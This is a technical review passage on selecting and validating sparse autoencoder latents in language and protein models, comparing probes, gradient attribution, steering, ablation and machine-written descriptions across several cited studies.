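Guo and colleagues also divide the gap between a probe's prediction and the attribution into three parts. Call the change that the probe implies ρ, so that in the first example ρ = 1 and α = 0. Let u be the average edit, γ the average gradient, and b the slopes from a linear regression of the output on all the coordinates of h. Finally, let v be the shift in the whole activation vector that usually accompanies a rise in the probe's score as large as the one the edit would cause. This is the activation pattern of Haufe and colleagues again. Then

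ρ = v · b

α = u · γ + e

where e is the covariance between the edit and the gradient over the inputs. Subtracting the second line from the first, and both adding and subtracting v · γ, gives

ρ − α = v · (b − γ) + (v − u) · γ − e

The first term, called the Stein residual, arises because b describes a line fitted through many prompts, while γ is the average local slope. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations.

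The second term comes from omitted variables. When a latent is more active in natural text, many other things about the activations usually differ too, and the probe's weight on the latent reflects all of these differences, but steering changes the activations only along the latent's own direction. Feature splitting can add to this term, because the activations of related latents are often correlated.

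The third term, e, is zero for steering because the edit is always the same. It can be large for ablation if the latent tends to be most active where the output is most sensitive to it.

Guo and colleagues give one example for each term. The last column is the real average change in the output, calculated from its value before and after the edit:

| Natural activations | Output | Edit | Probe (ρ) | Attribution (α) | Real change |
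|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | h³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (x, x) | h₂ | add 1 to h₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | h²/4 | set h to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the probe gives the correct change and the attribution gives twice the correct value. The ablation moves h from 2 to 0, both natural values, so a line through those two points gives the correct change. The gradient at 2 is steeper than that line, so the attribution is too large. Attribution is reliable only for small edits, and zeroing a strongly active latent may not be one.

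### The gap in four language models

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using an SAE at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving the last letter of a word and subtracting two-digit numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They compared only prompts that shared the same task, answer and length, because otherwise a probe would mostly have measured differences between answers.

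They selected candidate latents on 7,063 prompts with FDFI, a feature-importance method that allows for correlated latents but uses only activations and outputs. They then used 1,755 other prompts to compare each latent's attribution with its coefficient in a linear probe:

| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Sign of ablation effect correct, gradient | Sign of ablation effect correct, probe |
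|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

In the first column of numbers, which covers steering at the last token, a typical probe coefficient was 20 to 35 times as large as the effect per unit of steering. (The Llama figure comes from only 23 combinations of latent and task.) For latents chosen because they had the largest coefficients, the median ratio was above 100 in every model. This makes sense, since picking the largest coefficients also picks the largest overestimates.

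The sign comparison makes the probe look worse than it is. The probe's predictions had the right sign only 17 to 35% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe used only the last token, while the ablation covered every token except the first. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, around a third of the candidates had a noticeable attribution but a probe prediction of about zero, nearly always because the latent was never active at the last token. Probes that averaged over positions mostly avoided this problem, though they still overestimated the effects. The steering results are the fairer evidence against the probe, because the probe and the edit used the same token.

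For very small steering steps, the attribution matched the measured effect almost perfectly. This mainly confirms that the team computed the gradients correctly, because attribution is by definition the effect of a very small step. The larger steps are more informative. When the step equaled the latent's highest observed activation, the attribution still had the right sign for nearly all the latents. At five times that size, the measured effect per unit differed from the attribution by more than half for most of them.

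The difference can change which latent you would choose, as one prompt shows. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI ranked latent 102779 first of 39 candidates, but ablating it barely changed this probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised the probability to 0.403, even though it changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose this prompt after seeing their overall results, so it is only an illustration.

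Attribution ranked the most effective steering latent first in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with three for FDFI and one for the probe coefficient. In another test, each method was used to choose up to ten latents per task, which were then ablated on held-out prompts. The sets chosen by attribution always had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, and larger average effects than FDFI's sets in three of the four models.

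The ablation test counts any large change as a success, including one that makes the correct answer less likely. It also doesn't measure what else the ablation changes. All these experiments used latents selected for predicting the model's own output. Most targeted searches use labels that describe the input, so there is even less reason to expect their top latents to affect a particular output.

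### Input scores and output scores

Another way to find latents for steering takes less work because it doesn't need gradients or labels. It starts with the 20 tokens whose scores a latent's decoder direction raises most. Researchers find these tokens with the logit lens, which multiplies the direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* uses this list to define two scores for each latent.

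To compute the input score, the team took 20 to 100 passages where the latent was strongly active and noted the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are on the list.

The output score comes from one steered run on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". The team increased the latent's activation by ten times that of the most active latent. They then found the listed token that ranked highest in the model's predictions, and calculated

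(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is this value minus the corresponding value without steering. It is close to 1 if steering makes the model almost certain to produce a listed token.

Input and output scores were rarely both high for the same latent. Among 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, those in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Latents in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between usually scored low on both.

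Latent 9508 in layer 8 detects the word "primary" but doesn't steer the model towards it. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". In contrast, latent 8827 in layer 22, which promotes "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

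The input score is narrower than F1 because it only measures whether a latent activates on the same tokens that it promotes. A latent that is active just before the word "hair" would have an input score of 0, but it could still be an excellent predictor of sentences that are about to mention hair. These results therefore don't show that good predictors of a concept can't steer.

Without a filter, steered continuations of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens. Keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Filtering also helped within the later layers, so the gain didn't come only from discarding latents from early layers. But this test is somewhat circular, because the same list of tokens defines both the output score and the measure of success.

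AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, avoids that problem by rating whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. These are the average scores for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
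| ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from data for each concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The team reports a two- to threefold improvement, but this compares the third row with the first. The score with the filter was 1.9 times the score of their own unfiltered run in layer 20 and 1.2 times in layer 31.

AxBench also pairs each concept with a given latent, so filtering out a latent removes its concept from the average, while the other methods' averages include every concept. The output score is therefore a good way to identify latents that can steer, but it doesn't provide a better latent when the one for your concept fails.

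A few latents scored high on both measures, and they often promoted words that follow the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, steering with a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

### Which latents in a truth probe matter?

A probe can have a direction that affects the output even if most of the latents closest to that direction do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a linear probe for whether a statement is true. They told the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B to answer True or False questions incorrectly. For each latent, they computed the alignment of its decoder direction with the probe's direction, and the average size of the gradient of

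score of "True" − score of "False"

with respect to the latent's activation. The top 100 latents by alignment and the top 100 by gradient had 12 in common. Chance would give about 0.6, so the two rankings are related, but only weakly.

The team then ablated latents from both lists, an equal number from the probe's list only, and an equal number of random latents. These are the shares of answers that flipped:

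| Latents ablated | Main test (16 latents) | Average of five repeats (23 latents) | Held-out statements (28 latents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 13.0% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| On the probe's list only | 6.1% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

With 54 latents from both lists, 27% of the answers flipped. The order is the same in every test, but the gap between the first two rows is fairly small on held-out statements. Latents from the probe's list had a far larger effect than random ones, even after the team removed those with the largest gradients.

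Ablating the latents didn't make the model honest. In one test on 800 statements, it changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The latents seem to push the model towards answering "True", whatever the correct answer is.

Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 latents without using gradients, by combining alignment with how active each latent was. Ablating these flipped 17.6% of the answers, more than the 13.0% for the 16 latents on both lists. This is plausible, since ablating a rarely active latent can't have much effect on average. Their gradient ranking ignored activation too. The attribution for ablation includes activation, so it might have done better than either method.

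### Using a latent's neighbours

The usual way to choose many latents for steering is to take the top k by some predictive score. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, show that other sets can work better. They kept the top 50 latents, drew another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150, and steered Gemma-2-2B with all 100. Some of the 32 sets they made this way worked better than the top 100.

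This is weaker evidence against ranking than it sounds. If the latents in ranks 51 to 150 were all equally useful, around half of the random sets would beat the top 100 by chance. The experiment suggests that the order is unreliable further down the list, but because every set included the top 50, it doesn't show that the highest-ranked latents are poor.

Liu and colleagues blame feature splitting for the mismatch between a latent's rank and how well it steers. Two latents that cover parts of the same concept may have similar directions and steer about equally well, but one may be more active in the labelled examples and therefore rank much higher. Liu and colleagues go down the ranking, adding each latent and its nearest neighbours by decoder direction until they have k latents, with the neighbours drawn from a longer list of high-scoring latents. They multiply each neighbour's steering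 strength by its highest cosine similarity to any of the main latents, so less similar neighbours are steered less strongly.

The team tried this with four predictive scores, three tasks and two models. It raised the success rate in all 24 combinations, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was 4.5 points, from 80.8% to 85.3%, for steering Llama-2-7B away from toxic text.

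A latent's neighbours may also affect how strongly it has to be steered. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by at least 10 percentage points. They compared that strength with the latent's average cosine similarity to the 50 nearest decoder directions, which measures how crowded its surroundings are.

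Latents in crowded regions usually needed weaker steering. The rank correlation between crowding and the required steering strength was −0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, −0.29 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. There was no correlation in the deepest layer of Gemma-2-2B that Khan and colleagues tested. They explain that adding one direction also adds something along every similar direction, so weaker steering is enough if the neighbouring latents also promote refusal.

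Crowding could help someone decide which latents to try first, but they would still have to test them. The team tested only refusal, and had already removed latents that barely changed the model's output. Crowding also predicted only the order of the latents, not the strength they needed. The team tried only eight non-zero strengths, so the strength needed came out as 2, 3 or 5 for most latents in one Gemma condition.

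The same explanation suggests that a latent that is easy to steer because steering it also affects neighbouring latents may be less precise. Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work. According to *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), side effects are partly predictable from decoder geometry and activation statistics, but the best predictors differ between models and SAEs.

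### What predictive scores are still good for

One could skip prediction and rank every latent by attribution. This would take little compute, because once a backward pass has produced the gradient, one matrix multiplication gives the first-order effect of steering with every latent in the SAE.

A latent can change an output without being related to the concept. For example, it can make IGHJ4 rarer by damaging the end of an antibody's heavy chain. Requiring a latent to also predict the concept removes many such cases. Guo and colleagues also think predictive scores are useful for finding candidate latents, and they used FDFI to do this in several experiments.

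Predictive scores alone can be enough to choose latents for steering when the researcher uses many latents. Before adding neighbours, Liu and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B with latents chosen by mean difference. This raised the success rate for avoiding toxic text from 62.8% to 80.8%, while steering with the mean difference of the raw activations raised it to 67.9%. Wong and colleagues also steered models into other languages with latents chosen only by how often they were active.

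So predictive scores seem reasonable for listing candidate latents but poor for ranking them. The list should be fairly long, since the effective latent for "Turkish" ranked 23rd. It also helps to label what comes next in the text as well as what the model has just read, because a search that only labels tokens meaning "hair" could miss a latent that is active just before them.

### When steering or ablation fails

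A model may use a latent even when intervening on that latent doesn't have the expected effect, because the same information may be available elsewhere in the activations. This may have happened in Menon and colleagues' experiments with artificial languages.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested this with latents that respond to a single word and its variants. They set each latent to zero wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's score for that word. They then compared this change with the effect of zeroing random latents of similar activation. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, counting each combination of model and SAE separately, zeroing the single-word latents lowered the score significantly more than zeroing the random ones.

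The effects were often small, however. Latents for numbers lowered the score by 0.52 on average, but latents for ordinary nouns lowered it by only 0.06. The latents are active when the model has just read the word, so the test measures only their effect on producing the same word again. A latent for "primary" could fail this test and still be important for predicting "school".

The result also depends on the SAE. For the small model Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 18 of 25 layers with BatchTopK SAEs but in only 9 of 26 with GemmaScope SAEs. A researcher who used only GemmaScope might have concluded that single-word information matters in few of the model's layers.

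Cho and colleagues also checked how well the remaining activations still indicated the word. They applied the logit lens at the same layer and counted a word as recovered if its rank was no more than about twice what it had been before the ablation. The word was recovered for 96 to 98% of the latents with the LlamaScope SAEs and 62 to 71% with the GemmaScope SAEs on the two Gemma-2 models. Later layers could not have restored the word, because the measurement was made at the layer of the ablation, so the word must already have been present in the rest of the activation vector. In such cases, ablating one latent at a time will make every latent look unimportant, so ablating several similar latents together is a better test.

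Steering can also fail because the edit comes too late in the network or at the wrong token. For the single-word latents, ablations in late layers had the largest direct effect on the word's score, while those in early layers caused more disruption in the layers that followed.

### When steering succeeds

Changing a model's output by steering a latent doesn't by itself show that the model relies on that latent. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov changed verb agreement by steering a Pythia latent that normally follows the wrong noun.

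Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place claims like this on Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals. They use refusal as an example. If an activation pattern predicts refusal, you know that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If adding the pattern makes the model refuse, you also know that this intervention causes refusals under the conditions you tested. You don't know that the model normally refuses in this way, or that the intervention will work against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

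Counterfactual questions, such as which change would have made the model refuse a harmful request that it answered, are about a particular case. Joshi and colleagues point out that a correct answer for one run may not apply to other inputs.

Strong steering is especially weak evidence of how the model normally uses a latent, because it can push activations far beyond their natural range. Ablation gives somewhat better evidence, since it only removes activity that was already there. Swapping natural activations between the sentences of a minimal pair is better still.

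### From a shortlist to a confirmed effect

In practice, this suggests using prediction, attribution and intervention in that order:

1. **Choose the output first.** For IGHJ4, this could be the log-probability of an IGHJ4 ending minus that of an ending from another J gene, after the same first part of the heavy chain. Unlike the share of generated antibodies with each gene, this quantity has a gradient. It is also less likely to reward latents that simply damage the sequence.

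2. **Shortlist by prediction.** On the training data, collect the latents with the largest probe weights of either sign, the largest correlations and the best F1 scores. Add their close neighbours by decoder direction, even if their own scores are lower. A few hundred latents is not too many at this stage.

3. **Rank by attribution.** For steering, multiply each latent's decoder direction by the gradient at the tokens where you plan to steer. For ablation, multiply by the latent's activation as well, reverse the sign, and add up the results over all the tokens. Keep the sign of the total, because a latent that strongly suppresses the output is not a substitute for one that promotes it. For larger edits, average the gradient over several points along the way, as Brinkmann and colleagues did. Solinsky and Pakhomov's gradient screen missed some important latents, so it is worth testing a few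 low-ranked ones too.

4. **Intervene on held-out inputs.** Steer with the top latents at several strengths, starting within their normal range of activation. Compare them with random directions of the same length, and with other latents that are active equally often. Measure outputs that should stay the same, such as the light chain's genes or the fluency of a text. Then ablate the latents, singly and in groups, on inputs that have the concept. As in the earlier stages, keep near-copies of the training data out of the held-out inputs.

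## Targeted search compared with unsupervised discovery

All the searches described so far start with a concept that someone has already named and labelled. Many SAE latents match no such label, and unsupervised discovery is the attempt to work out what those latents respond to.

### What is fixed beforehand

In a targeted search, the researcher chooses a concept and looks for latents that match it, whereas in unsupervised discovery the researcher starts with the latents and looks for the concepts they represent. Both usually use an SAE trained without labels, so the same SAE can serve for both. In a targeted search, the names of the latents come from the labels, but in discovery a person or a language model has to write them after looking at examples.

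| | Targeted search | Unsupervised discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | examples with and without the concept | none at first, but some to check the names |
| Main cost | labelling the data | describing and testing each latent |
| Typical error | giving the concept's name to a latent for a proxy | accepting a plausible description that is wrong |
| Cannot find | concepts nobody thought to label | concepts that no single latent represents |

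A targeted search can partly make up for the last problem by using a group of latents or a probe. Neither targeted search nor unsupervised discovery can find anything in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Once the labels exist, testing every latent against them takes little compute, but describing latents is more expensive. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, paid $28.76 to have a language model judge 141 latents, about 20 cents each. They estimate that judging all 2,048 latents in their SAE would cost about $420. At the same rate, judging the 131,072 latents in the SAE from the parts-of-speech study would cost about $27,000.

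Simon and Zou compared every latent with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, a method between targeted search and unsupervised discovery. It covers all the latents but can label them only with concepts already in the database, so it amounts to 433 targeted searches at once.

### Machine-written descriptions

Across the layers of ESM-2, fewer than 20% of latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept, though about 25% did in the best layer. To go beyond these concepts, Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 randomly chosen latents. For each latent, Claude received about 40 proteins with activations ranging from zero to the latent's maximum, along with the proteins' database entries, the positions where the latent was active and the amino acids at those positions.

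They then gave Claude each description with the database entries of other proteins, and asked it to predict the latent's highest activation in each protein. The median correlation between the predicted and actual values was 0.72. A description's accuracy correlated only weakly (0.11) with how well its latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept, which suggests that many latents without a match still respond to something describable.

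Claude predicts only one number per protein, so a description can do well on this test even if it is wrong about which part of the protein activates the latent. Claude also had the database entries when it made its predictions, so the result doesn't show that the descriptions would work for a protein about which nothing is known.

The mix of test proteins also affects how accurate a description appears. Simon and Zou chose proteins to cover the whole range of activations, so strong activations were much more common than in an ordinary sample. Suppose a latent is strongly active in one protein in 1,000, and its description matches 90% of those proteins and 5% of the others. In a test set where the latent is strongly active in 10 of 38 proteins, it would be strongly active in about 87% of the proteins that match the description. In the full database, it would be strongly active in fewer than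 2% of them.

Descriptions can still help researchers decide what to check. Claude described latent f/9046 as responding to enzymes that use UDP, a carrier molecule, to attach sugars. Most of the proteins that activated it had no labelled binding sites, but one had labelled sites right next to the positions where the latent was active. Simon and Zou used this to propose binding sites in the other proteins, though they say confirming them would take more work.

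In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) added a check that doesn't depend on a description. They compare the three-dimensional structures of the regions that activate a latent and treat similar structures as evidence of a real pattern. They also have a language model describe the latents and match them to more than 20 annotation sources.

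Silberg and colleagues' pipeline found at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a database that classifies proteins by structure. It also found 615 latents, out of 10,240, that activate on consistently similar structures in metagenomic proteins, which researchers know only from DNA collected in the environment. They used these latents to match at least 8,077 metagenomic proteins to better-known ones.

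The 615 latents are only 6% of the total, but they pass a harder test than predicting activations from database entries, because these proteins have no annotations. The practical value of the matches depends on how many an ordinary search for similar structures would also find.

### A simple filter for the Boltz-1 latents

Jedryszek and Crook wanted to avoid paying to test latents that turn out to be uninterpretable. Their SAE has 2,048 latents and takes its input from the middle of Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures. The pipeline has three steps:

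1. **Stability.** Train two more SAEs with different random seeds, find the most similar decoder directions in them, and keep latents with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.5.
2. **Intruder test.** Show a language model five stretches of protein with certain amino acids highlighted. Four come from places where the latent is active and one doesn't. The latent passes if the model picks out the odd one at least half the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
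3. **Description.** Have the language model describe the latent, then test the description against annotations of the proteins.

The stability filter worked fairly well. Then Jedryszek and Crook tried a simpler one, which finds the amino acid that most often activates a latent and keeps the latent if that amino acid accounts for at least half of its activations:

| Filter | Latents to judge | Latents that pass the intruder test | Latents for functional sites among them |
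|---|---|---|---|
| None | 141 | 17 | 5 |
| Stability | 17 | 9 | 1 |
| Most common amino acid | 25 | 14 | 4 |

The simple filter found more of the passing latents with about the same number of tests per success, and it needs only one SAE. It also ranked latents better over the whole range, with an average precision of 0.77 compared with 0.40 for stability.

The main reason seems to be that the intruder test mostly measures amino-acid identity. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted got 36.3% of the trials right, slightly more than the language model's 34.3%. In 150 trials where the intruder and the other examples had the same most common highlighted amino acid, the model got 15.3% right, no better than guessing. So the filter may predict which latents this model scores highly rather than which latents are meaningful. Jedryszek and Crook also came up with the filter after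 seeing the results for the same 141 latents. They had sampled these latents from a frequency range chosen after an earlier experiment found no effect of stability.

The checks of the descriptions are more convincing. Each description names a kind of amino acid and usually a context, such as "histidine or cysteine that binds zinc". The amino acid was right for all 17 latents, but the context was confirmed in only 11 of the 16 testable cases. For example, the language model described one latent as detecting proline at structural boundaries, but the latent activates on 86.5% of all prolines, so "proline" would have been a better description.

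The test for a context compared a latent's activations with other amino acids of the same kind. This comparison matters a lot for the latent that detects histidine in the HRD motif, a short sequence found in kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate groups). The motif's histidine is 4,516 times as common among the latent's activations as among all amino acids, but only 114 times as common as among histidines. The latent's preference for histidine can't explain the second figure, which is still very high.

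This latent also shows how much a targeted search depends on having the right label. The latent is active on only 0.3% of histidines, so its F1 for "histidine" would be close to zero. For "histidine in an HRD motif", it finds 9 of the 23 examples with a precision of 0.53, for an F1 of 0.45. That would easily pass the rule Haque and colleagues used, because the concept is rare, but would fall just short of Simon and Zou's cut-off of 0.5. Discovery can supply the more specific concept, and a targeted search can then measure how well the latent matches it.

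The pipeline nearly failed because the language model could initially write only 16 tokens per answer. With that limit, its accuracy was 17% even on 20 latents known to detect single amino acids. Raising the limit to 512 tokens increased its accuracy to 97%. Without testing on these known latents, Jedryszek and Crook might have concluded that the latents were uninterpretable.

### Are SAEs better suited to unknown concepts?

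Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. The original title, as cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), ended with "not to act on known concepts". In the newer version, Peng and colleagues say that SAEs may be useful for known concepts too.

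"Unknown" here means that the researcher can't say beforehand which concept will answer the question, though the concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it makes people click on headlines.

Their case starts from a pattern in earlier results. Well-known negative results, such as the comparison on 113 datasets and AxBench, come from tasks where the researcher specifies a concept and then tries to detect it or make the model produce it. In the positive results, the concept is the answer. For example, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had just written a line of verse ending in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was already active, and the next line ended with that word. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and interventions supported the idea. (They used a close relative of an SAE.)

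The pattern is suggestive, but Peng and colleagues base it on a few papers whose results they already knew. There are also exceptions. LangFIR starts from a known language and steers better than other methods that use the same data. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs scored almost as well for automatic interpretability as fully trained ones. This is a problem for discovery, which relies on descriptions to tell meaningful latents from the rest.

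Peng and colleagues attribute the poor results for known concepts partly to the information that an SAE loses. This can't be the whole explanation, because an SAE could make the remaining information easier to use, as ReLU did in the earlier example with two properties stored in one number. So researchers have to test whether latents help a linear probe, and on the 113 datasets the latents usually didn't help.

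They also argue that the methods that beat SAEs on known concepts can't easily produce a list of new ones. For example, you can't use a sarcasm probe to find out that surprise was the relevant concept. An SAE gives you a long but finite list of fairly specific candidates. Their specificity matters because the "rabbit" latent would have been much less informative about rhyming if it had been active for all animals.

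Like SAEs, topic models and language models can propose concepts. In an earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Movva and colleagues compared an SAE with several such methods. According to Peng and colleagues, the SAE gave more statistically significant hypotheses, and raters found them more helpful. The same five people wrote both papers, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

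I find the last part of the argument the most persuasive, though it needs a qualification.

Once a researcher has a name for a concept, they can label the data for it directly, without using the SAE. A latent that misses half of the headlines about protests would make a poor detector, but its misses do little harm to the hypothesis that protests attract clicks, because the new labels don't depend on the latent. Testing hypotheses with these labels catches false ones, provided the researcher uses new data, but it can't reveal concepts that the SAE missed.

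None of this is a reason to avoid a targeted search when the aim is to understand the model. The search for IGHJ4 was useful for that purpose, not for detecting the gene. Solinsky and Pakhomov already knew what a plural was, but their search showed them that Pythia has separate latents for plural people and plural objects. A more accurate probe on raw activations wouldn't have shown them that.

In such cases the researcher knows the concept but not how the model represents it. The search can even turn up a set of narrower concepts that the researcher couldn't have listed beforehand, which fits Peng and colleagues' definition of an unknown. But defending a targeted search this way requires both a high F1 and evidence that the latents reflect the model rather than one particular SAE. Any claim about how the model uses the latents also requires interventions.

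### Using labels to generate hypotheses

Movva and colleagues' method combines the two approaches. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps:

1. Encode each text with a trained SAE.
2. Select the latents that best predict a label, for example with an L1-penalised regression.
3. Have a language model compare texts that strongly activate each selected latent with texts that don't activate it, and describe the difference.

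If the label is the number of clicks on a headline, the result is a list of hypotheses such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". The second step is the same as in a targeted search, except that the selected latents are treated as possible explanations for the label instead of representations of it. Similarly, Adams and colleagues used a probe for nuclear proteins and found a latent for the signal that directs these proteins to the nucleus.

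An L1 penalty helps here because it tends to select only one of several similar latents, which reduces duplicate hypotheses. But it can still select a latent like C in the earlier French example, which only corrected another latent. That latent's description would then be a false hypothesis about French texts. Labelling the data for the described concept and testing that concept alone would reveal the error.

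Confounders are harder to detect. For example, one website might publish more headlines about protests and also have more readers. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* changes the selection step to account for such covariates, so a latent has to predict clicks beyond what the website already predicts, but the researcher still has to know which covariates to include.

Another risk is testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) treats the latents of an SAE trained on separate texts as a list of hypotheses, then tests them statistically on the data of interest. The list is long, but it is fixed before the researcher looks at the outcomes, so the researcher can use standard corrections for multiple tests.

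The same approach works for studying language models. Peng and colleagues mention a study that used SAEs to find what predicts people's choices between two model responses. The study found that people chose toxic responses surprisingly often in some of the data, a pattern few would have thought to label for beforehand.

### Matching latents to gene sets

*Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024) uses labels to name latents rather than to select them. Its tool, scFeatureLens, works with models of gene expression, meaning how active each gene is in a cell. For every latent, it compares the 1% of cells with the highest activation against up to 1,000 cells where the latent is off. It finds the genes whose predicted expression differs between the two groups, then looks for matching gene sets in the Gene Ontology, a database that links genes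 to biological processes and functions.

For an SAE trained on human bone marrow data from the model multiDGD, this method assigned at least one term to 4,374 of the 5,318 active latents, or 82%. That is far above the share of ESM-2 latents that matched Swiss-Prot, but the two figures measure different things. The average multiDGD latent had about 95 terms, which is too many to really name it, and some had over 400.

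Some of the overlap is expected, because Gene Ontology terms range from very general to very specific, and several terms often describe the same process. Some may also be due to chance. Schuster counted a match when its p-value was below 0.01, and the search returned 2,499 different terms. If the p-values were not corrected for multiple tests, a latent unrelated to any of these terms would match about 25 of them on average.

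The tool is probably more useful for exploring than for naming. Many latents that were active in only a few cells didn't correspond to known cell types, so an ordinary analysis could have missed them. A researcher can also start a targeted search from the unsupervised results by looking up which latents match a process such as stem-cell proliferation.

### Adding labels to the training

The SAE itself can also learn from labels. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, reserve one latent for each concept in a list of protein functions and leave the other latents free. They train a linear predictor for each concept and use its direction, up to a scaling factor, as the encoder direction of the reserved latent. The total loss is

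loss = reconstruction error + prediction error + violations of known rules

The rules come from the Gene Ontology. For example, a protein that has a specific function must also have any broader function that includes it. When the predictor gives a concept a probability above 0.5, the method also raises the reserved latent's activation to at least the average activation of the free latents, so that the reserved latent doesn't go unused.

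These are the average results for predicting protein functions in the model ESM2-15B, where Fmax is the best F-score over all thresholds and AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve:

| Method | Fmax | AUPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.444 | 0.379 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.537 | 0.522 | 0.751 |
| ProtSAE | 0.579 | 0.487 | 0.797 |

ProtSAE does much better than an ordinary SAE and about as well as the linear probe. This is expected, since each reserved latent contains a linear probe. The researchers built in the close match between latent and concept, so it isn't evidence that the model's activations would naturally separate into these concepts.

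In one experiment, Liu, Lei and colleagues let the reconstruction error change the predictor's direction, which it normally can't do. Reconstruction improved slightly, but the AUC fell sharply. So the directions that best predict these concepts seem to differ from those that best reconstruct the activations, which would help explain why ordinary SAEs often have no good latent for a given label.

ProtSAE suits someone who needs a latent for each known concept, for steering or monitoring, but a new list of concepts requires a new SAE.

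### When a search finds nothing

It is often said that targeted searches miss abstract concepts. There is some reason to think so, as Haque and colleagues' best TopK latents for IGHJ4 each activated at a single position, and they turned to an Ordered SAE for what they call higher-level latents. But a failed search can have several causes, and only some of them have to do with how the concept is represented:

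| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A probe on the model's activations fails | the layer has no linear representation of the concept, or the labels are poor |
| That probe works, but a probe on all the latents fails | the SAE lost the concept |
| A probe on all the latents works, but no single latent does, whatever the pooling rule and threshold | several latents represent the concept together |
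| Testing every latent finds one that the shortlist left out | the ranking missed it |
| An SAE with another random seed has a matching latent | the first SAE happened not to learn one |

A researcher therefore needs the third result, preferably in several SAEs, to claim that no single latent represents a concept. The results for IGHJ5 suggest a joint representation, but Haque and colleagues tested only 500 shortlisted latents and averaged each latent's activation over the whole antibody. Testing all 24,576 latents, and using the maximum activation as well as the mean, would make the conclusion much firmer.

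The choice of pooling method is especially likely to matter for abstract concepts. The label "sarcastic" applies to a whole review, but a latent for sarcasm might activate only on the word that reveals it, so averaging its activation over the review could make it too weak to detect.

A researcher can test the search itself with a control. They take a latent already in the SAE, use its on/off state as the label, and flip some labels to imitate errors. If the search doesn't return that latent, the problem is in the method. Jedryszek and Crook found their 16-token problem with a similar control.

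Schuster provides the clearest evidence that causes far removed from the observed data can lack a latent of their own. She simulated gene counts from several layers of hidden variables, trained an autoencoder on the counts, and trained SAEs on its internal representation. Because she knew the true values, there were no labelling errors. Single latents matched the counts and the hidden variables directly behind them almost perfectly, but none matched the variables at the start of the process.

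However, much of that information was already missing before the SAE was applied. A linear regression on the autoencoder's representation also recovered the original variables worst, so the first row of the table explains at least part of the failure. The SAEs had no significant advantage over simpler methods such as principal component analysis.

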